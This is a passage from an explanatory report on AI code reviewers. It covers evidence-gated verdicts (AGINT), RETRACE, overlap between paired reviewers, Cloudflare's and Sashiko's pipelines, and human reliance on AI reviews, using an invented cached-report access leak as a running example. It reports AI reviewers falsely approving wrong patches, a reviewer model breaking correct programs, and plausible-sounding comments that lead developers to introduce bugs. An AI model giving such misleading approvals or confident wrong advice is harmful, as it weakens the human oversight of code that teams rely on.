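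Such a check can also reject valid reasoning. In a test on 20 known memory bugs, Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The program confirmed 18 of those 88, or 36 when the model attempted the translation five times and the researchers combined the results. Those 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The program never confirmed an invalid explanation, but even with five attempts, a team that required its confirmation would have discarded 52 valid ones, largely because the model left facts out of the translation.

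### Rules for when a verdict is allowed

AGINT takes the decision about whether there is enough evidence away from the model and gives it to an ordinary program. The model proposes entries for an evidence record, and the program gives each field one of four grades:

| Grade | What the field contains |
|---|---|
| Open | nothing |
| Filled | an explanation without a valid reference |
| Cited | a reference to a file and line that exist |
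| Witnessed | a result that the program observed by running the code |

Stronger claims in the model's output don't raise the grade. If the output claims a reproduced crash, the field's grade can't go above "cited" until the program runs the code and detects the crash.

The model judges a patch by analysing a sample of the tests and recording whether it predicts each would pass. The program rejects an approval if the model has recorded a predicted failure, and rejects any verdict while a required analysis is missing. The model must also make the strongest case for the opposite verdict and identify its least certain prediction.

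Approvals have extra requirements. The model must redo its least certain prediction, confirm that the tests it expects to pass exist, and account for the tests it didn't trace. The model therefore can't approve a patch just because it found nothing wrong.

He and colleagues tested parts of AGINT with GLM-5 on SWE-bench-Live. F1 for rejecting wrong patches was 0.268 with Ugare and Chandra's template. It rose to 0.301 when AGINT kept a lasting record of the same template's entries and showed the model what was missing, and to 0.383 with AGINT's own template and rules. The full version, which added the extra requirements for approvals and cleared old search results from the model's view, reached 0.543. Those last two changes together produced the biggest gain, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

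Longer reviews don't seem to explain the improvement. When He and colleagues limited AGINT to the number of turns the plain agent had used, its score stayed the same. The benefit was much smaller on the harder DeepSWE set, where GLM-5 with AGINT still failed to reject about 90 of the 100 wrong patches. They claim no effect for Opus 4.8, where the differences were small.

AGINT doesn't check whether the cited code supports the model's interpretation of it, so the second invented approval of the cached-report change would earn the grade "cited" even though it cites line 5 for a false claim.

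The "witnessed" grade is much more reliable, but it can only support a rejection. In a separate test, AGINT could run code and had to reproduce bugs in 142 pairs of faulty and corrected Java programs. It reproduced the fault in every faulty program and in none of the corrected ones, though it tried to in 138 of them. Given 475 warnings of possible null-pointer crashes in real projects, it reproduced the crash for 293, compared with 253 for an agent with an ordinary command line. The other 182 warnings may still describe real bugs.

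### Working backwards from the patch

A patch can follow from careful reasoning and still solve the wrong problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, present RETRACE, which looks for this mismatch in three steps:

1. Without looking at the finished patch, a model reconstructs the case for the repair from the issue and the coding agent's record of its work. It sets out the evidence, the reasoning and the intended change.
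2. Without looking at the issue, the model reads the patch and its context and describes the problem that the patch seems to solve.
3. The model compares this description with the real issue and the patch with the intended change. If either pair doesn't match, it tells the coding agent what to revise.

Hiding the issue in the second step matters because a reader who knows what a patch should do may think the code does it even when it doesn't.

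Li and colleagues measured how many issues from SWE-bench Verified the agents solved. They compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its patch with the issue in view and then revises it:

| Agent and model | Issues | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
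| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 120 | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 120 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

RETRACE did best in all four comparisons. With OpenHands and GPT-5 mini, however, Self-Refine achieved most of the gain, and RETRACE solved only four more issues than Self-Refine. On a 120-issue sample with mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 60 issues alone, 68 with either reconstruction by itself, and 73 with the full method. Each figure comes from a single run.

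These results show that RETRACE leads to better patches, but they don't give its false approval rate. A wrong final patch may be one that RETRACE accepted, or one that the agent was still revising when it ran out of attempts.

The method also seems better suited to patches that miss their purpose than to patches with harmful side effects. A model given the cached-report change without its description would probably identify it as a fix for slow reports. That matches the developer's purpose, so the comparison could miss the leak.

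### A record for the cached-report change

A useful evidence record can be quite short. This one assumes the same two callers as before, `show_page` and `email_report`, in invented files.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Nobody gets a report without passing an access check. | the existing check, `reports.py:5-6` |
| Change | The function returns cached reports early. | `reports.py:2-4` |
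| Return on line 9 | The access check runs first on every path. | `reports.py:5-9` |
| Return on line 4 | The function doesn't check access first. | `reports.py:2-4` |
| Callers | `email_report` checks access, but `show_page` doesn't. | `mail.py:21`, `pages.py:14` |
| Counterexample | Alice opens report 17. Bob, who has no access, then opens it through `show_page`. | a new test, in which Bob receives the report instead of an error |
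| Not checked | Calls that the program chooses at run time. | a search for `get_report(` finds only direct calls |
| Verdict | Reject | the counterexample breaks the rule |

A careless reviewer could leave out the row for line 4, which is the one that matters. A team can reduce that risk by having a program create the rows. The program can easily list every `return` in a changed function and can get most of the callers from a call graph. The model then has to explain every row, including the inconvenient ones.

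If the developer moves the access check above the cache lookup, the reviewer can complete a record for an approval. Both return rows would cite that check, and the counterexample row would list the failed attempts, including Bob's request for a cached report. The "not checked" row might stay the same, but it would no longer matter for this rule because the function itself would check access regardless of the caller.

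### Can demands for evidence make judgement worse?

Opus 4.5 raised far fewer false alarms on the hard pairs of patches when it used the semi-formal template, which puts the evidence before the verdict and requires an argument for either answer. The demand for evidence therefore does not seem to have made it more suspicious. Requests for explanations and fixes did make reviewers more suspicious in the study by Jin and Chen, but those prompts asked for the verdict first, and the longest one asked for a justification only if the answer was no.

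AGINT's extra requirements for approvals are more likely to have this effect. On SWE-bench-Live, Opus 4.8 made about six fewer false approvals and about five more false alarms with them, which suggests it mostly became stricter. GLM-5 made about 18 fewer false approvals and about seven more false alarms, so its judgement improved. On DeepSWE, Opus made fewer errors of both kinds. A team that adopts an evidence requirement therefore needs to test it on correct changes as well as wrong ones.

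The team also has to decide what happens when the reviewer can't complete the record. If the change passes anyway, the requirement achieves little. If an incomplete record counts as a rejection, the reviewer will block correct changes whenever the code is hard to trace, much as Sistla and colleagues' program rejected five of the eight equivalent pairs. The reviewer could instead report that it hasn't established whether the change is safe, and a person could start by checking the rows it couldn't complete.

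## Adding a second reviewer or a second stage

A second reviewer prevents a false approval only when it rejects a wrong change that the first reviewer approved. If both reviewers miss the same bugs, the team runs twice as many reviews and gets nearly the same verdicts.

### How much two reviewers overlap

The Django experiment, in which Claude models judged 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones, shows how large the overlap can be. Shen and colleagues compared Opus at medium effort with Haiku at high effort, patch by patch. These are the results for the wrong patches:

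| | Haiku rejects | Haiku approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus rejects | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Opus approves | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Total | 27 | 28 | 55 |

If a team rejected every patch that either model rejected, it would still approve the 21 wrong patches that both models approved. That is 38 per cent of the wrong patches, compared with 47 per cent for Opus alone.

The pair would have done much better if the two models' errors were independent, meaning that Opus's verdict on a wrong patch gave no clue to Haiku's. In that case the two approval rates could simply be multiplied:

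```text
if independent:  26/55 × 28/55 = 24%   (about 13 patches)
in fact:         26/55 × 21/26 = 38%   (21 patches)
```

The second line uses Haiku's approval rate on the patches that Opus had already approved. Haiku rejected 49 per cent of all the wrong patches, but only 5 of the 26 that Opus had approved, or 19 per cent. A team choosing a second reviewer needs the 19 per cent figure, because the 49 per cent includes many patches that Opus would have stopped anyway. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 19 per cent figure runs from about 9 to 38 per cent. Two of Haiku's 90 verdicts at this setting were malformed and counted as rejections, so it may have caught one or two wrong patches only by accident.

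### The cost in false alarms

Rejecting a patch whenever either model rejects it can't reduce false alarms and may add some. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches and Haiku rejected 4. The paper doesn't say how many they both rejected, so together they would have rejected between 4 and 6 (11 to 17 per cent). Overlap helps here because a correct patch that both models reject counts as only one false alarm.

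Opus alone had a Youden's J of 0.47, and the pair's would be between 0.45 and 0.50. The pair is stricter than Opus alone, but it may be no better at telling wrong patches from correct ones. The opposite rule, rejecting a patch only when both models reject it, would cause at most two false alarms but approve 33 of the wrong patches (60 per cent).

The published counts also show what would happen if a team ran one model at two effort settings and rejected whenever either run did:

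| Reviewers | Wrong patches approved (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Youden's J | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, medium | 26 | 2 | 0.47 | $0.095 |
| Opus, medium and high | 24 | 2 | 0.51 | $0.215 |
| Opus, medium, with Haiku, high | 21 | 4 to 6 | 0.45 to 0.50 | $0.102 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 | 0.38 | $0.008 |
| Haiku, medium and high | 24 | 9 | 0.31 | $0.012 |

A second Opus review would catch two more wrong patches but more than double the cost. A Haiku review would catch five more for less than a cent, but raise some extra false alarms. The two Haiku runs often disagreed, but much of that disagreement was about correct patches, so combining them gives a worse result than Haiku at high effort alone. Reviewers therefore need to differ in which bugs they miss, not just in their verdicts.

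Repeating the same review would probably add even less. Shen and colleagues reran Opus at high effort on 20 of the patches, and none of the verdicts changed. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 per cent.

### Why reviewers miss the same patches

Some wrong patches were hard for every reviewer to catch. In an additional analysis by Shen and colleagues, the patch under review explained 56 per cent of the variation in whether reviewers caught the error, and the model and effort setting explained 5 per cent. A panel of all nine settings would have unanimously approved the two wrong patches that a bug had removed from the sample.

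All three reviewer models also came from Anthropic, and each worked from the same prompt, issue text and code. The prompt told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters, so two reviewers could notice the same defect and dismiss it for the same reason.

Doubtful labels can also make the two models' errors appear to overlap more than they do. For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the failing test may require more than the issue specified. If both models reasonably approved one of these patches, it still appears in the table as a shared miss.

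A team can try to keep reviewers from making the same errors by varying the model, the code each reviewer sees or the instructions it gets. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues gave one model different slices of the same C++ changes, the faults it caught with each slice only partly overlapped. A new instruction can also help. In both CR-Bench papers, the same model found more known bugs when asked to look again for what it had missed.

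### Claude reviewing GPT-5.5, and the reverse

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model reviews code better than the model that wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to return either the original program or a corrected version. Hidden tests scored the programs before and after review.

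| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Fixed by the reviewer | Broken by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Opus | Opus | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

Opus was the better reviewer of both models' drafts. On GPT-5.5's drafts, it beat GPT-5.5's self-review by six tasks, which could be partly luck. On its own drafts, it beat GPT-5.5 by a statistically significant margin. Review by a different model therefore didn't reliably beat self-review, which suggests that the reviewer's strength mattered more than whether it had written the code.

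The experiment can't fully separate those two explanations because it tested only one pair of models, and one was stronger. Opus also solved more puzzles alone (106) than it did when reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts, at about half the cost. A strong reviewer can ignore the draft and solve a short puzzle from scratch, but it can't easily do that with a change to a large repository.

Self-review worked better than one would expect if models were simply blind to their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, although some of those failures may have been trivial. Xiang and colleagues describe one case in which Opus fixed a GPT-5.5 draft just by removing formatting marks that had prevented the scoring program from reading the code, and they don't say how many other fixes were this simple. Opus repaired only 3 of its own 10 failures, and GPT-5.5 also repaired 3 of those 10.

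GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus's 106 working programs. In one, it replaced a correct method for finding medians with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that helpful reviewers make small edits and harmful ones rewrite, but they didn't count rewrites, and their examples fit the idea poorly. They credit Opus with a careful repair that is listed as GPT-5.5's in their table, and in one of the few Opus drafts that GPT-5.5 fixed, it replaced the whole method.

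None of these figures is a false approval rate, because the reviewer never had to decide whether the draft was acceptable. The prompt also invited fixes for inefficiencies, which could lead the reviewer to change working code. Xiang and colleagues propose first asking the reviewer whether to intervene. If the reviewer were used as a gate, its answer to that question would determine whether the change is approved.

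### Specialists and a coordinator at Cloudflare

Another way to make reviewers differ is to give each one a different job. Cloudflare's system uses up to seven specialist reviewers, each with a prompt that lists what to flag and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for instance, looks for ways around access controls but ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

The coordinator, which filters the specialist reviewers' findings and gives the verdict, uses the most capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The specialists use cheaper models.

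Seven specialist reviewers give a team fewer than seven chances to catch each bug. In the cached-report example, a new cache lookup returns a report before the access check runs. The performance reviewer would probably approve the cache, the documentation reviewer would have nothing to flag, and perhaps only the security and code-quality reviewers would look for the leak.

The cache change might not reach the security reviewer. Cloudflare saves money by sorting changes by size. A change of up to ten lines counts as trivial and gets one general reviewer and a coordinator running on a cheaper model, unless a file's path suggests security work, in which case it always gets the full team. The cache change adds four lines to `reports.py`, so it would count as trivial under the published rule.

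Cloudflare reports 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The average review cost $1.19 and produced about 1.2 findings, a number Cloudflare deliberately kept low. The code-quality reviewer, which seems to have the broadest job, produced 87 per cent of the findings graded critical.

Engineers overrode the system in only 0.6 per cent of merge requests. This suggests that it rarely blocks a change engineers badly want to merge, but the rate doesn't measure false approvals, because nobody needs to override an approval. Cloudflare doesn't report how many bugs the system missed or how many true findings the coordinator dropped. It acknowledges that the reviewers struggle with bugs that depend on timing and can't confirm that every system using a changed interface has been updated.

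### Where a filter can lose a true finding

A true finding can disappear at several points in a system like Cloudflare's. The rules in this table are Cloudflare's, and the failures are invented ones for the cached-report leak:

| Stage | Rule | How the leak could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Ignore theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. | The specialist thinks it unlikely that two people will request the same report. |
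| Coordinator's filter | Drop speculative findings, and read the source if unsure. | The coordinator feels sure that the callers check access, so it doesn't look. |
| Verdict | Approve if there are some warnings but no risk to production. | The coordinator grades the leak as a warning. |
| Later rounds | Treat a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix". | The developer also assumes that the callers check access. |

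A filter after the specialists can't find anything new unless it reviews the change itself, so the losses multiply:

```text
bugs reported = bugs the specialists find × share of true findings the filter keeps
```

If the specialists find 70 of 100 bugs and the filter keeps 80 per cent of them, the system reports 56. Filters tested elsewhere lost at least 20 per cent of the true findings in some cases. The path-checking filter at Tencent dismissed up to a quarter of the real bugs, and in Lu, Jiang and colleagues' study of C++ faults, filtering the comments nearly halved the share of faults found.

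A coordinator could still prevent some false approvals. In more than half of the false approvals in the Django experiment, the reviewer had described a specific functional concern, and a second model could have decided that it mattered. But a coordinator that checks only reported findings would have had nothing to check in the silent approvals, which made up over a third of the false approvals. The second stage has to examine the change itself to catch those, preferably before it sees the first verdict.

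A team can measure how many correct findings its filter drops by saving every dropped finding with the reason and having a person check a sample. It should also compare the dropped findings with bugs that turn up later.

### Sashiko, a reviewer for the Linux kernel

Gushchin (2026) announced a public reviewer of this kind for the Linux kernel in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko reads every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. It runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing.

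Sashiko's documentation compares its review process to a team of specialised reviewers. The first stage considers the purpose of the change, the second compares the code with its description, and the third traces how the code runs. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the next four stages cover memory and other resources, locking, security, and hardware. The eighth stage merges the concerns and tries to prove or disprove each one to reduce false alarms, and the ninth writes the review as an email. A true finding is most at risk of being dropped in the eighth stage, especially if failing to prove a bug counts as disproving it.

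Gushchin tested Sashiko on known bugs. Kernel developers who fix a bug often add a "Fixes:" line naming the commit that introduced it, so the faulty change can be reviewed afterwards. Gushchin reports that Sashiko found 53 per cent of the bugs in 1,000 recent, unfiltered cases, up from just over 30 per cent a couple of months earlier. He credits better models, process changes and better prompts for parts of the kernel, so the gain can't be attributed to the stages alone. He doesn't explain how he decided whether a comment matched a bug.

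The test includes only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so their score had to be zero, and it leaves out all the bugs they caught. This makes it unfair to compare the tool with them, as a copy of Sashiko's project page does when it calls the tool "in some sense" above human level. Gushchin's more modest claim that a reviewer is useful if it finds half of what people missed holds up better. He adds that reading the code could never reveal some of the 1,000 bugs, such as certain build failures and performance problems.

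The test contains no correct patches, so it can't measure false alarms. After reading some of the reviews, Gushchin judged that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial points. He asked for a vetted set of correct commits to test it on. The kernel maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) replied that Sashiko had got "quite a bit wrong" and was much noisier than a related set of prompts running on Claude, though he still planned to fix bugs it had found in his own patches. Another developer, pbonzini (2026), wrote in *Everyone insane or what?* on the Linux news site LWN that most colleagues he had spoken to found the false alarm rate acceptable.

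### Can a wrong comment create a bug?

Finding half of the known bugs doesn't prove that a reviewer improves the code. In another LWN comment, *False positive identification rate*, iabervon (2026) pointed out that a developer who believes a convincing false alarm may change correct code and break it, although people usually treat false alarms as only a waste of time. If a reviewer catches half the bugs but its other comments lead developers to introduce twice as many, the code gets worse.

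An invented example shows how often that would have to happen. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches contain a bug, the reviewer catches 53 of them, developers fix all 53, and the reviewer also makes 300 mistaken comments:

| Share of mistaken comments that lead to a new bug | New bugs | Net change in bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 47 fewer |
| 10% | 30 | 23 fewer |
| 18% | 54 | 1 more |

In the same thread, Paf (2026) called the worry overblown. In that one user's experience, Sashiko had never been wrong when it firmly called something a bug, and its weaker comments were usually phrased as doubts. In another comment, LWN's *Neat* (2026), a developer described a review tool, apparently Sashiko, that correctly spotted a mistake but also proposed solutions that the developer "allowed to confuse me".

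In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's reviews broke about one in eight of Opus's correct programs. The reviewer made the changes itself, so no developer could reject them. For a tool like Sashiko, we still need to measure how often developers act on a mistaken comment and how often the revised patch is worse than the original.

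## How people decide with an AI review in front of them

When an AI review is only advice, a person still decides whether to approve the change. That person can catch a bug the AI reviewer missed only by reading the code, and the AI review can change how they read it.

Take the cached-report change again, in which a new cache lookup returns a report before the access check runs. Suppose an AI reviewer summarises it as "Adds caching; access control unchanged" and leaves one comment, about how long cached reports should live. This review could mislead a person in three ways:

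| Effect | What the person does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention goes to the flagged lines | thinks about cache lifetimes instead of access | a controlled experiment |
| Silence passes for clearance | assumes access is fine because no comment mentions it | reviewers' own accounts |
| The summary replaces the code | reads the summary and never traces the early return | reviewers' own accounts |

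### Attention goes to the flagged lines

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs with planted issues. In some reviews the developers worked alone, and in others they started from a ChatGPT Plus review that they could edit or add to. In the rest, the researchers gave them a review that correctly listed every planted issue and told them it was AI-generated.

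The developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They commented mostly on the places its review pointed to, while developers working alone commented on widely varying places. Starting from ChatGPT's review didn't help them find more high-severity issues. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarises the experiment, notes that they did find more low-severity ones but saved no time and felt no more confident.

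With only 29 developers, the experiment could have missed a modest gain on serious issues, and ChatGPT has improved since 2024. But the developers stuck to the flagged places even when the supplied review was perfect, so a better AI reviewer would make this focus less harmful but probably wouldn't remove it. Focusing on the flagged places also makes a second human reviewer less useful, because two people who start from the same AI review are more likely to miss the same bug than two who work alone and look in different places.

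For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four authors work. Among respondents asked how they use AI for review, 79 per cent used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading. Most said that AI had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). These answers are more favourable than the results of the 2024 experiment, either because the tools have improved or because people misjudge their own reviews, and the survey can't show which. Only 9 per cent of the people invited gave usable answers.

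### Silence and summaries

In the same survey, 54 per cent of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues found helpful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

Some interviewees who trusted AI review to clear up defects said they now reviewed at a higher level and worried less. Most survey respondents (71 per cent) said their reviewing had shifted towards matters such as design and intent. This division of labour is sensible if the AI reviewer reliably handles the details. But the details these reviewers would leave to the AI include defects such as an early return that skips an access check.

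An invented example shows how much this can cost. Suppose a person working alone catches half of all wrong changes, and an AI reviewer also catches half, which is roughly what the better settings managed in the Django experiment. The person rejects everything the AI rejects, so the outcome depends on how carefully they read the 50 wrong changes (out of 100) that the AI approved:

| How the person reads | Wrong changes the person catches | Wrong changes merged |
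|---|---|---|
| No AI review, normal care | 50 of 100 | 50 |
| AI review, normal care | 25 of 50 | 25 |
| AI review, catches one in five | 10 of 50 | 40 |
| AI review, doesn't read the code | 0 of 50 | 50 |

A person who stops reading loses all the benefit of the AI review. The second row is also optimistic, because it assumes that people and AI reviewers miss different bugs.

The evidence on fluent summaries is less direct. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) argues that the speed and fluency of generated code can create an illusion of correctness, and a well-written review could plausibly do the same. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described AI comments that made no sense but sounded reasonable, so people changed the code to match and introduced problems. This suggests that a wrong comment can lead to a bug, but it is one person's account and doesn't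 show how often this happens.

### Why people find AI-written changes harder to approve

People may also read a change differently when they think AI wrote it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, recruiting them through open-source projects and LinkedIn. About 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

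Of the 225 who answered an open question about approval, 158 (70 per cent) described AI-written pull requests as harder to approve than human-written ones. They gave these reasons, often more than one each:

| Reason | Share of the 158 |
|---|---|
| The code may not fit the project's context or constraints | 40.5% |
| The intent is unclear, or the submitter may not understand the change | 29.7% |
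| Nobody clearly owns the code or can answer questions about it | 29.7% |
| The code looks right but may be subtly wrong | 29.1% |
| Needless complexity or duplication | 27.2% |
| Too much code to review | 26.6% |
| Weak or misleading tests and explanations | 15.8% |
| Security, safety or legal concerns | 9.5% |

The 70 per cent figure is probably inflated, because the question asked what makes approving AI-written changes more difficult. But when a more balanced question on the same survey asked respondents to compare the evidence they need, 61.1 per cent still said they require more for AI-written changes, while 27.6 per cent said about the same and 11.3 per cent said less.

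The kind of evidence also changes:

| Respondents' usual practice | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve once they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

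This is the right approach to a wrong change that looks plausible and passes its tests, such as the cached-report one. Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect the tests (65.0 per cent, against 52.1 per cent for human-written changes) and to rewrite part of the logic themselves as a check (20.5 against 11.1 per cent).

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, seems to draw on the same 239 people, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its respondents didn't reject changes just because AI wrote them. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, and validation beyond the automated checks. They also wanted a contributor who answers questions and someone who will take responsibility for the code after the merge.

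### Does that caution show up in decisions?

In experiments that vary only the label on the code, people mostly don't become stricter when they think AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the author's stated seniority (junior or principal engineer) and whether the author disclosed using AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but the AI disclosure did not.

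*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read four Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not scrutinise it more closely.

The largest of these experiments, by Singh and colleagues (2026), asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, labelling the revision as human or AI work had no reliable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to directly measuring false approvals by people, and it suggests that simplifying a change would prevent more of them than labelling it.

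Smaller and older studies have had mixed results on the effect of labels showing who wrote the code. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the author appeared to be a machine. In another, with 28 participants, disclosing that a model wrote the code led people to check some things more thoroughly.

The survey and the experiments may both be right. The experiments change the label and keep the code the same, but real AI-written pull requests may also be longer, fit the project less well, or come from someone who can't explain them. Most of the reasons given in the survey concern those differences. People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, especially when they have a long queue of changes to review.

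### What people catch in instructions for agents

Some changes have no tests, so only review can catch their mistakes. This can be true of changes to instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which list the commands coding agents should run and the files they should leave alone. In one example, a file required the agent to build with a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist when the rule was written.

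*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed files containing instructions. In 71.9 per cent, nobody substantively reviewed the instructions. Of the AI reviews, 39.5 per cent were superficial, meaning that they described the change without judging it. A hurried person could easily think that such a review had found no problems.

People and AI reviewers also raised different concerns. Completeness and factual correctness made up 24.6 per cent of people's concerns but 5.4 per cent of the AI reviewers'. Surface structure made up 2.8 per cent of people's concerns and 19.0 per cent of the AI reviewers'.

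Yang and colleagues then gave three agents the full repositories and checked whether they raised the same points people had. Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised between 1.3 and 3.9 per cent of the 1,962 human concerns, far below the 21 to 31 per cent that models found on ordinary code in SWE-PRBench.

The title overstates the results. The answer key contains only concerns that people raised, so the agents get no credit for finding real problems that people missed. The researchers also turned off web access, which would have helped with facts such as version numbers. Still, the agents' comments overlap so little with people's that a team replacing its human reviewers with one of these agents would lose nearly all the points those reviewers raised about instruction files.

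### How much human review is left

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company nearly reached it ten months later, and review changed a great deal along the way:

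| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received a written comment fell from roughly 44 to 31 per cent. The number of pull requests had more than tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. People seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and spread it over more changes, though some may have approved without comment because they read carefully and found nothing wrong.

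By the end, the company had labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-written. People were no less likely to review these pull requests than others by the same author in the same month, and they left about 9 per cent more comments on them. So the decline seems to come from the volume of work rather than special trust in AI-written code.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and He, Agarwal and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after someone notices the problem, and a leak like the one in the cached-report example could go unnoticed for months. The study has no data on defects or outages, and it covers only one company, which set no limits on spending for AI tools.

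Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Throughout the study period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that had no traces of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The rate fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, but they were already getting less review than others in early 2024, before they had agents, when their rate was about 50 per cent.

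*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved such changes faster when they came from developers who owned little of the code, possibly because those developers took on easier tasks.

AI review doesn't seem to have relieved the pressure on reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of respondents had used AI for review, but those who had were slightly more likely to struggle with the volume. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. An earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), found that developers acted on 73.8 per cent of automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

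### Reserving some changes for a person

Teams differ widely on when a person must review code. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian require human review of every pull request, while the company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review code. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 per cent required disclosure and 74 per cent required human involvement. Human involvement may mean just that the contributor must understand and take responsibility for the code, which is weaker than requiring independent approval.

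Between these extremes, a team can reserve risky changes for people and let AI approve the rest. On GitHub, a team can do this by limiting Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. The company in the July 2026 study also began automatically approving some pull requests after an AI review. He, Agarwal and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance which changes can skip human review and to track the code that people no longer read.

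It is hard to sort changes by risk without reviewing them first. For instance, a rule based on size or file path could easily miss the cached-report change. It would be reserved for human review if the rule covered every function containing a permission check.

There is little evidence that such policies prevent false approvals. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure, fuller review discussions and different code-quality outcomes. But projects that write policies may already be more careful, and their policies cover much more than who approves a change. A person can also satisfy an approval rule without reading anything. At the company He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, about half of the pull requests got a human approval with no comment.

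The order of the two reviews may matter as much as the rule. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two designs at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that showed the AI review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred to see the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that seeing it first has a drawback. A team could keep the person's first reading independent by hiding the AI review until they have written down which code paths they traced and what they concluded.

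*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* recommends adding steps before a developer accepts generated code, such as a checklist or an explicit confirmation. Newman and colleagues instead suggest that developers run an AI review on their own changes and deal with its comments before asking a person to look. This would save reviewers time, but a change may look safer than it is once every AI comment has been resolved.

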